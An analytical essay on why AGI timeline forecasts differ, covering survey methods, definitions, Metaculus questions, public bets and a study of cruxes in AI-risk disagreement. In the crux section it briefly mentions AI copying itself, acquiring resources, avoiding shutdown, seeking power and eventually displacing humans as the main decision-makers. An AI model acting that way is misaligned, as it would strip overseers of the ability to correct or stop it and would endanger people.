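Surveys can ask for the year in which the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50%, or for the chance that it arrives within a fixed number of years. Both questions should produce the same forecast, but they don't. In 2016, the median answer to the first question was 40 years, while people asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. People who are given fixed years generally make later forecasts. AI Impacts pools the two groups, so its published date falls between theirs and would be later if everybody had been given fixed years.

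Each respondent gives only three numbers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to them, which gives that person's probability for every year, and then averages the curves. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the average curve for HLMI in the 2023 survey reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. The median researcher's own 50% year could be quite different, although people often call 2047 the median researcher's date.

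Suppose a survey has five respondents. Three give HLMI a 50% chance by 2045 and an 80% chance by 2070, while the other two give it no chance this century. The median of their 50% years is 2045. Averaging their probabilities gives 30% for 2045 and 48% for 2070, so the average doesn't reach 50% until after 2070, more than 25 years later than the median date.

LEAP reports the middle answer, so its 2050 and the 2047 from AI Impacts are different kinds of number.

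The choice of curve also matters for events that people think are remote. Someone might give full automation a 10% chance within 20 years and a 20% chance within 50. To find this person's 50% date, an analyst has to guess how the curve continues. A Weibull curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 200 years, and a lognormal curve after nearly 290. Both are standard choices for waiting times, and the respondent's answers don't favour either. AI Impacts uses a gamma curve. The fixed years in its survey questions go no further than 50 years ahead, so full-automation dates like 2116 depend partly on that choice.

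### Why jobs come later than tasks

Occupations consist of tasks, so full automation of labor should be feasible by the time high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists. But respondents in all four surveys put it decades later.

Deployment time can't explain this, because AI Impacts told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both events. It also told them to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in jury service. That should rule out respondents reserving a few jobs for people, though some may have skimmed the instructions.

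The definitions alone can't explain a gap of 56 years. One could argue that an occupation is more than its tasks, because a project manager also has to notice which task needs doing and fit it together with everybody else's work. But noticing and fitting together are tasks too, and the definition of HLMI includes every task. For this distinction to produce the gap, respondents would have to think that machines could outdo people at each separate thing a manager does and still need half a century to become managers.

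*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* points to two other differences between the questions. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about full automation considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated, before they gave a date.

The assumption about disruption could affect the answers of people who expect a world war or a long ban on AI research, but it would take many such people to delay the combined date by 69 years.

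I think the exercise with occupations is a more likely cause. Someone asked about "every task" may picture writing, driving and arithmetic, while someone who has just named the hardest job to automate, perhaps surgeon or research mathematician, will have that job in mind. Both questions ask about "every" task or occupation, so the date depends on the last ability machines acquire, but only the occupations question makes people think about what that might be. We can't confirm this from the survey because AI Impacts changed the wording and the preceding questions at the same time.

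The gap is also much smaller at lower probabilities. In 2023 the combined forecast reached 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for full automation, only ten years later. So the two groups of answers differ most about how long the hardest cases might take. If some respondents think a few occupations will resist automation for centuries, averaging the curves makes the 50% date much later, as it did with the five imaginary researchers.

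Portfolio reports that AI Impacts still finds the size of the gap unclear after the 2024 survey and thinks differences in definitions and wording may explain part of it. Anyone can choose a date to suit an argument, because the same survey supports both the claim that researchers expect AI to beat us at everything by 2042 and the claim that they don't expect it to be able to do all our jobs until 2098.

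### What LEAP's 2050 refers to

LEAP uses a two-part definition of AGI. In its April and May survey, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) described a commercially available system that meets both of these conditions:

- It can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
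- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the same post defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person is much harder than beating 90% of professionals, so anyone quoting the forecast should use the fuller definition.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The much-quoted date of 2050 assumes that they will. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly 80% of 50%, or 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional forecast has to reach 62.5%, which lies between the experts' 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. A straight line between those points gives about 2057. These figures are approximate, because medians from separate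 questions don't strictly multiply, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" slightly overstates the experts' confidence.

In most respects LEAP's definition is easier to meet than HLMI. It leaves out physical work, allows failure on a tenth of the tasks and lets the machine cost five times as much as a person. Yet LEAP's date comes eight years after the latest AI Impacts date. An easier definition should produce an earlier date, so something other than the thresholds must explain the gap, perhaps who answered or how the organisations combined the answers.

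LEAP's experts also think AI will probably have large effects by 2040, even though they expect AGI later. In the same survey, they rated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, they gave a 70% chance that AI would be at least a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, including a 35% chance that it would rank higher still. Their median forecasts put the chance of AGI by 2039 at only about 20%. Their 2050 date for AGI is therefore not evidence that there is plenty of time to prepare for AI's effects.

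### When the panel has to agree

LEAP asks panellists to predict when more than half the panel will accept that AGI exists, so their answers depend on their colleagues' judgement as well as on the technology. A panellist who expects AGI in 2045, and expects most colleagues to take five years to recognise it, should answer 2050. One who expects most colleagues to accept AGI before it exists should give a date earlier than their own estimate of its arrival.

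FRI had done something similar in its 2022 forecasting tournament, which asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. The median superforecaster gave a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Relying on one person's judgement makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgement as well as the progress of machines.

The blogger titotal worked out how much difference this can make, using another LEAP question about whether AI progress by 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. Imagine a panellist who thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She also thinks the panel will recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and will wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

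0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.21 + 0.15 = 36%

Taking 36% as her own belief about rapid progress would overstate it by more than half. Even an unbiased panel can produce this effect. If she thought the panel would be wrong 10% of the time in either direction, her answer would be 28%. Symmetrical errors pull every answer towards 50%, so the answers overstate the probability the forecaster gives to unlikely events and understate it for likely ones.

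LEAP instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid", so their answers are not probabilities that progress will be rapid. Suppose the panel has 57 members, of whom 49 would say "rapid" if progress were rapid and 13 if it weren't. Our panellist's best answer depends on the scoring rule. If the scorers penalise the square of the error, as FRI does, she should give the average of the two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, which is about 21 people or 37% of the panel. If they penalise the absolute error, she should give the more likely outcome, which is 13 people or 23%. (titotal's results are two or three points lower.)

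FRI's report originally presented the result as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a footnote described it as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid". Respondents could easily have confused the two as well, since the question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. We therefore can't tell which question people thought they were answering, or how much of the 23% reflects beliefs about AI rather than about the panel.

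After titotal raised the problem, FRI corrected the report in three places. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. FRI also defended asking about the panel's votes, which researchers can count. It argued that a question about progress itself would be impossible to score because experts may disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. FRI's Ezra Karger gave the example of a panellist, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens but can still usefully forecast what his colleagues will say. Karger added that several kinds of evidence supported each of the report's main findings, so an error in one question did little to weaken the report overall.

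I find the argument for scoring convincing, and titotal accepts it too. It justifies adding a question about the panel, but not dropping the direct question. titotal suggests asking people for their own probabilities first, then for what they expect the panel to say. The difference between the two answers would show how much they trust the panel.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected that even the "slow" scenario is wildly optimistic. It has household robots making coffee and loading dishwashers in some modern homes by the end of 2030, though more slowly than people do. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. If the slowest option is fast, people may anchor on it, treating fast progress as normal and adjusting their other answers to match. This would make the panel look more optimistic than it is.

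LEAP's question about AGI has fewer problems. It asked panellists for a probability and a year for a majority to agree that AGI had arrived, rather than for a percentage of the panel, and the answer choices didn't include any scenarios. The answers could still differ from when panellists expect AGI itself, because they may expect it to be recognised late or early. Nobody is likely to test a system against leading professionals in every office occupation, so a delay of several years seems plausible. That would be enough for someone who expects AGI in 2045 to answer 2050, but not for someone who expects it in 2028.

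### Metaculus's two questions

Anyone can register on Metaculus and submit forecasts, and the site updates its combined forecast as they arrive. It has two long-running questions about AGI, which are resolved by tests rather than a panel's opinion.

For "weakly general AI", one system has to do all of the following:

- Reliably pass a text-only Turing test of the kind used for the silver award in the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest.
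- Score at least 90% on a difficult version of the Winograd challenge, in which the reader has to work out what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams.
- Learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to explain its own answers or describe what it is doing in the game. On 26 July 2026, the median date on Metaculus's question list was 23 August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters.

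In 2023 the median date was around 2026. Since then, AI has reached near-top scores on exams much harder than the SAT, yet the median has moved more than two years later. There are good reasons for this shift.

The forecast date has moved later partly because time has passed and weakly general AI hasn't arrived. Suppose forecasters give it a 30% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't arrived already. The median wait is then about two years. If a year passes without it and they still think the chance is 30%, the median wait is still about two years, so the date moves a year later even though nobody has become more pessimistic about AI.

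The other reason is that somebody has to carry out the tests. The Loebner Prize no longer runs. Frontier models have trained on so much of the internet that nobody can show they saw fewer than ten SAT exams. A company that can sell a model for office work gains little from teaching it an old video game under Metaculus's conditions. So the forecast is probably largely about when somebody will bother to satisfy the rules, or when the site's administrators will decide that a system has come close enough.

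The question on the first "general AI" has harder criteria. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which judges try to expose the machine. It must also score at least 75% on every subject in a broad set of exams and 90% on average, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. In July, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032.

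Of these conditions, the robot is probably the furthest from today's products. If AI meets that condition last, the forecast date is effectively the date when a robot can build model cars. A sceptic could accept 2032 for that and still expect AI to need another 20 years to outdo professionals in every office occupation.

Metaculus's date for general AI is about 18 years earlier than LEAP's, even though only Metaculus requires a robot. Metaculus's exams are much narrower than LEAP's standard, which partly explains the difference. Metaculus forecasters also choose to take part, and people who spend their spare time forecasting AGI may well find it more plausible than most people do.

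### One definition, many answers

If definitions explained most of the disagreement, researchers who received the same definition should give similar dates. The technology site Cybernews tested this, more or less, in a poll of 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), it defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. The respondents answered as follows:

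| When will AGI exist? | Share |
|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% |
| Within two years | 24.3% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% |
| Later, or no clear answer | About 30% |
| Never | 3.9% |

People who read the same definition of AGI in the same week disagreed about whether AGI already existed. The phrase "a wide range" is vague enough to explain some of the disagreement, since one respondent may have thought of ten kinds of task and another of a thousand. But the definition doesn't explain all of it, because respondents also disagreed about what AGI would require. In the same poll, 52.4% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be.

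Someone can believe that current methods won't lead to AGI and still expect it soon, so the 52.4% are not necessarily sceptics about timing. In fact, 66% of respondents said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years. The two groups add up to more than 118% of the sample, so at least 18% of respondents, or about 19 people, must belong to both. They think either that AGI needs a breakthrough and will get one soon, or that the breakthrough has already happened.

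For superintelligence, the share who said a breakthrough was needed rose to 69.6%, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Respondents to an older and larger survey seem more sceptical about current methods. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that in a 2025 survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, more than three-quarters doubted that scaling up current approaches would be enough. We can't conclude that researchers changed their minds between the two surveys. Someone who expects AGI from larger models with a few ordinary improvements could doubt that scaling is enough and also deny that a fundamental breakthrough is needed.

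The Cybernews poll is decent evidence that researchers disagree widely under one definition, but poor evidence of what share hold each view. It had 103 respondents, so 22.3% is 23 people. Even if Cybernews had picked them at random, the true share could easily have been anywhere from about 14% to 30%, and neither account of the poll explains how it chose them. It accepted authors of preprints, which anyone can post without review, and its respondents' specialities ranged from AI safety to autonomous systems. Of the respondents, 43.7% were in Europe and only 21.4% in North America, where most of the leading companies are.

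### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts has far larger samples, but most of the people it invites don't answer. For the December 2024 survey it wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed 1,580.

A low response rate doesn't skew the results if the people who answer have the same views as those who don't. Suppose that half of all researchers expect HLMI before 2042 and half expect it later. If 12% of the early group reply and only 8% of the late group, the overall response rate is 10%, but 60% of the answers come from the early group. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring about characteristics the organisers could look up, such as where people work, but they couldn't look up the views of people who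 never replied.

Thomas Dietterich, a prominent machine-learning researcher, read the questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey and declined to take part because he objected to their framing, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. The article is mostly about the questions on human extinction, but a researcher who declines the survey because of those questions doesn't give a date for HLMI either. If people who dislike talk of extinction also tend to expect AGI later, the published date is too early.

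Another gap in the sample probably shifts the date in the opposite direction, making it later. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies now publish less in the venues it searches, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, as Portfolio reports. These researchers see unreleased models first, and the heads of their companies expect AGI much sooner than academics do. But the researchers also have money and careers at stake, so including them would add bias as well as knowledge.

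SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, published by the non-profit Palisade Research. Palisade recruited the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that people from safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews are weak evidence of what a typical engineer at these companies expects.

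Some people who don't build AI also give early dates. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, though few of them train models for a living. They may have taken their dates from AI companies' statements. If so, their agreement adds little independent evidence.

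A survey's age matters more than usual when the technology changes this quickly. Respondents to the latest AI Impacts survey answered before GPT-5 existed, and their answers were about 21 months old when the results came out. LEAP's panel answered much more recently, but the information available to it changed during the survey. The best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Mythos figure was twice as long, but it came out three days before the survey closed, when most panellists had probably already answered.

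Unlike separate surveys, a panel can follow the same people over time. Between the summer of 2025 and the following spring, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Silver's scale of one to ten. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, which suggests individual experts change their minds fairly slowly. By contrast, when the AI Impacts date moves five years in 14 months, nobody can tell how much of the change comes from researchers revising their views and how much from new researchers joining the sample.

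All of these surveys also predate the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. FRI would have to ask the same panel its AGI question again to learn whether the proof changed the forecast of anyone who had said 2050.

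## How to find out what two people disagree about

Asking the same panel the same question again would show whether anyone's date had moved, but it wouldn't show why the dates were so far apart to begin with. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists 14 mistakes that Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, often sees in discussions of timelines. One of them is forecasting very different things while using the same words. Two people can check whether they are doing this in four steps:

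1. Both stop using the word "AGI" and say again what they believe.
2. Both say how likely AI is to do certain concrete tasks by certain dates, with the same tasks and dates for each of them.
3. If their answers match, they were arguing about a word. If not, they look for the point in their reasoning where they part.
4. Each names something that could happen fairly soon and would change their mind. Where they expect different results, they bet.

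### Banning the word

The first step comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, whose *Verbal Disputes* (2011) borrows an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everybody agrees where the man and the squirrel were at each moment, so once somebody separates the two meanings there is nothing left to argue about.

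Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. To test for this, the two people ban the word and look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. Roughly, a sentence is part of the dispute if agreeing that it was true would lead them both to accept the original sentence, and agreeing that it was false would lead them both to reject it. If they can't find such a sentence, the dispute was almost certainly verbal. If they find one that contains another word they may be using differently, such as "understand", they ban that word too and repeat the test.

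Chalmers applies the test to Pluto. If two people arguing about whether Pluto is a planet can't say "planet", they will struggle to find anything else to disagree about. Many disputes are only partly verbal, though, and the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another. People can also agree in words alone. Huang and Agüera y Arcas both say that AGI has arrived, but when Huang said it in March, he meant that an agent could produce a hit app, while Agüera y Arcas meant that the first large language models were already general.

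Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute would be to declare it over. Chalmers makes an exception for words in laws and contracts, where the meaning has practical consequences. When Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had created AGI, the two companies' lawyers could have agreed about everything the models did and still had reason to argue over whether they counted as AGI.

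### The same tasks by the same dates

Even if two people avoid the word AGI, their claims can be too vague to compare. Both could accept that "machines will soon do most of our thinking" and picture quite different worlds. So they need to list tasks and specify for each one how often the system must succeed, what it may cost, how much help it may have and who judges the result. One item might be "By the end of 2028, a system on general sale will prepare a small firm's annual accounts from its raw records without help, and an accountant will find no serious error in nine cases out of ten." Each person then gives a probability that each item will come true.

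It also helps to ask both people what today's systems can do, without using the word "AGI", so that they don't argue about its threshold. If they disagree, they have either seen different evidence or interpreted it differently, and they can find out which by looking at the same results together. If they agree about today's systems but not about those of 2030, they disagree about the trend.

### A mostly verbal dispute

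Chen and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that current models have general intelligence, while the median LEAP expert put AGI at 2050. They appear to disagree by about 25 years.

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers suggests replacing the contested word with two new ones, one for each side's meaning. Here AGI₁ could stand for the breadth and depth of an ordinary person's thinking, and AGI₂ for LEAP's standard of beating leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Here is how the two sides compare without the word "AGI":

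| Statement | Chen and colleagues | Median LEAP expert |
|---|---|---|
| Today's models converse like people and win olympiad gold medals | Yes | Compatible with the forecast |
| Today's models beat leading professionals in every office occupation | Not claimed, and not needed for general intelligence | No |
| Some system will do that by 2050 | No forecast | As likely as not, if it happens this century |

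In the table, neither side denies anything the other asserts. The second row fails Chalmers's test, although it looks the most like a real disagreement. If Chen and colleagues agreed that no model can beat leading professionals in every occupation, they would still say that models have general intelligence, because no human can either.

The dispute may be about more than words. LEAP's median doesn't show what each expert believes, and LEAP didn't ask its experts about the argument in *Nature*. Some of them may believe, like Maudlin, that behaviour is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine built to imitate people. Those experts and Chen's group could also avoid the word "intelligence" and ask what each side expects the models to do. If one side expects the models to fail at a task and the other expects them to succeed, they have a factual dispute that they can test. If both expect the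 same behaviour, any remaining disagreement is about the nature of minds and doesn't affect when a machine will be able to do an accountant's job.

Chalmers allows that a few concepts may be so basic that people can have a real dispute about them and be unable to state it in other words. His example is a language whose only moral word is "good". Somebody might claim the same for "understanding", but LEAP's forecast is about performance at work, so a disagreement about understanding would not explain the 2050 date.

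Chen and colleagues have a more substantial dispute with Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. The three critics also object to the definition, and they think models judge badly when evidence is thin or mixed. Each group could predict how next year's models will do on such cases.

### A substantive dispute

Daniel Kokotajlo and Gary Marcus debated AGI in June 2025 on the Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*. According to the episode description, Kokotajlo predicted AGI by 2028 based on trends in computing power, and Marcus argued that nobody had solved basic cognitive problems from his 2001 research.

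Kokotajlo and Marcus still disagree when they stop using the word "AGI". Kokotajlo expects a system that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as the best humans, and does virtually everything they do faster and more cheaply. In November 2025 he thought there was an even chance of such a system by 2030. Marcus has made predictions for 2029, which people can bet on with play money in Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*. He expects that human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs, that pure language models will still hallucinate, and that specialised models will still beat general chatbots in many fields, such as protein folding and logistics.

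If Kokotajlo's system exists by the end of 2029, there will be no desk job in which human experts far outclass AI. Marcus expects there will still be many. A bet between them would have to specify desk jobs, because Marcus could otherwise win by pointing to physical work such as plumbing. This disagreement does pass Chalmers's test. If they agreed in 2030 that experts still far outclassed AI at much desk work, Kokotajlo would accept that AGI in his sense had not arrived. If they agreed that AI beat the experts at all of it, Marcus would have little reason to deny that AGI had arrived, at least if the system was as reliable as the people it beat.

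Marcus and Kokotajlo have access to the same public results, so they probably don't disagree about the evidence. Marcus thinks high scores come mostly from tasks that resemble the training data, which is a judgement about what current systems can do. Kokotajlo thinks more computing power will keep producing more ability, and that AI will take over much of the research that improves AI, so they also disagree about the trend.

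People who give an event very different probabilities can easily arrange a bet. Suppose Kokotajlo gives some event a 40% chance by the end of 2029 and Marcus gives it 5%. Marcus could offer to pay $80 if it happens in return for $20 if it doesn't. By his own probabilities, Kokotajlo expects to gain 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20, or $20. Marcus expects to gain 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 80, or $15. Both would expect to gain at any odds that imply a probability between 5% and 40%. Chen and colleagues couldn't arrange such a bet with the median LEAP expert, because they haven't made a prediction about the future.

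### Three questions that divide forecasters

A crux is a question whose answer would substantially change someone's mind. Sarma and colleagues name three that they think account for much of the disagreement about timelines, and say what evidence would help settle each.

The capability crux is whether present methods will lead to AGI if companies keep adding computing power and data, or whether somebody has to invent a new approach first. Kokotajlo and Marcus disagree mainly about this. Rising benchmark scores can't settle the question, because both camps expect them. Sarma and colleagues would instead test whether models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more can handle unfamiliar problems, cause and effect, and long, multi-step tasks. But nobody yet has a reliable way to tell real generalization from very clever interpolation between known examples.

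The diffusion crux is how quickly AGI would change the economy once it existed. Current adoption is weak evidence either way. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, according to a 2023 Reuters report by Krystal Hu, but sign-ups don't show whether businesses have reorganised around AI. People's impressions of how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. In a METR trial by Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but people may still misjudge how much they help.

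The takeoff crux is how fast AI will improve after it reaches human level. The two sides may have to avoid the term "slow takeoff" too, because people define it differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, calls it slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If superintelligence arrived two years after human-level AI, but the economy had already doubled over four years, Christiano would call the takeoff slow and Bostrom would not. The best evidence is the share of AI research that AI does by itself. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should revise their assumptions if that share passes 50%. However, AI companies keep most of the relevant records private.

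### A bet on ten tasks

Marcus has made a real bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks on 30 December 2024:

- Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
- Do the same for a new novel.
- Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
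- Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
- Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction.
- Write a screenplay good enough for an Oscar.
- Make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.
- Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check.

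Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The books, the screenplay and the discovery must need little or no human involvement. A panel of judges that both men accept will decide. Several systems may share the work, as long as there isn't a separate one for each task. A task counts even if nobody has had AI do it, provided the judges think it was feasible with, say, $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. This rule avoids the problem with Metaculus's old video game, where AI might fail simply because no company tried.

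Both men chose these tasks with AGI in mind, and they agree that success at eight of them would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Marcus's earlier lists included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the two men left physical tasks out of the bet so that it wouldn't depend on robots.

Brundage needs AI to do eight of the ten tasks, which is harder than it sounds because three of them are the prize-winning books, the screenplay and the discovery. If AI did the other seven but failed at these, he would lose. One reader commented that those three are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. If AI fails at all three, Marcus will win, but people who think AGI means the abilities of an ordinary person will learn little from the result.

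If AI succeeds, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it fails, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. Readers can infer almost nothing about Marcus's beliefs from the odds, since accepting made sense if he gave AI any chance below 91%, and both men warn against trying. They also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so the loser only gives up the choice of charity, and people can be bolder when they have so little to lose.

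The bet is open until the end of 2027, and the judges may take months after that. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance, but they hadn't seen the models released since. Marcus also made a shorter-term forecast, quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. AI systems have since probably made the clearest progress on the last task, given how much mathematics they translated into Lean in 2026.

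### Tasks that nobody can score

Marcus and Brundage revised even that task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. They limited it to proofs that rely on mathematics already available in computer-readable form, or that need only a small amount of extra reading. They suggested using 20 papers from different fields and requiring success on all 20. That is a clear test, unlike "Pulitzer-caliber", because committees of sensible people disagree every year about which books deserve a Pulitzer. A panel of judges can settle who won the bet, but the loser may reasonably think other judges would have decided differently.

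Marcus's predictions for 2029 have the same problem. It's unclear how many jobs count as "plenty", or how far ahead an expert must be to "far outclass" a machine. The person who set up the market on Manifold plans to settle the predictions by some sort of general consensus, but admits that this isn't well defined and so won't bet.

Sometimes the task is clear but the record of how it was done is not. *Hurtling through 2026* contains an example. Its writer had predicted that an AI could make a decent two-hour visual novel (a simple choose-your-own-adventure game) from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models judged that this had probably come true early, because shops were selling games advertised as almost entirely AI-made. But the shops' descriptions weren't specific about the prompts, and the forecaster suspected that most of the games had needed a lot more human help than one paragraph. The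 forecaster still thought that an AI with a good harness could probably make such a game from one paragraph.

A vague forecast is hard to clarify or score afterwards. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil tried to work out why their predicted dates differed. A later commenter thought the discussion had held up well and that Kokotajlo had been somewhat too aggressive about 2024, but couldn't tell exactly what he had expected.

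### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, has made the most careful attempt to find cruxes. Its study examined the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The study is more useful for judging how well the procedure works than for estimating when AGI will arrive, which it did not cover.

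*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project with 11 people who were sceptical of the risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their main task was to find questions, most of them due to be answered by 2030, whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100.

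The sceptics' median risk forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4 came out, so the drop was not mainly due to the sceptics.

Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain their disagreement. They also disagreed little about the next few years. One of the best cruxes anyone found was whether METR or a similar organisation would discover before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for a typical pair with one person from each group, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

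Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes, including AI's near-term effects on the economy and progress in many of its abilities. The concerned group would have learned most from results in alignment research, and the sceptics from new lethal technologies or demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said that real demonstrations would change their views. It would be interesting to ask the same 11 sceptics whether the break-ins of July 2026 changed their views.

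Another good crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. If people whose judgement you trust have all changed their minds by 2030, they have probably seen something important. But this crux doesn't help anyone decide what to look for in the meantime.

The two groups nearly agreed on how likely AI is to become very capable this century, but not on when it would take charge. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They were also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over us as we have over other species. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

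The study had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how much ordinary disputes would shrink. The participants may also have missed better cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues invite readers to suggest some. Still, if 80 hours of work finds a question that closes a twentieth of the gap, most of the disagreement must depend on things that nobody will observe by 2030. Disputes about AGI dates can have the same problem. Somebody whose median is 2050 expects AGI to be absent in 2030, and so do many people whose median is 2035, so its absence then would do little to settle their disagreement.

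### When both sides expect the same near future

Thomas Larsen of *AI 2027* and Sayash Kapoor of "AI as Normal Technology" ran into this difficulty at a two-day workshop in July 2025. With the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, they tried to find something about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and to their surprise, they couldn't. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two groups had in common, which Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

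They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system would outscore the best humans on nearly every existing benchmark, even ARC-AGI-3. Yet none would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably do an ordinary chore like booking a flight to Paris on a normal website. They also all expected that what they called strong AGI, the kind of system Kokotajlo has in mind, would probably not arrive before 2029, though the three *AI 2027* authors thought the odds were close. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Eli Lifland's 2035, but the group's forecasts have since moved earlier again.

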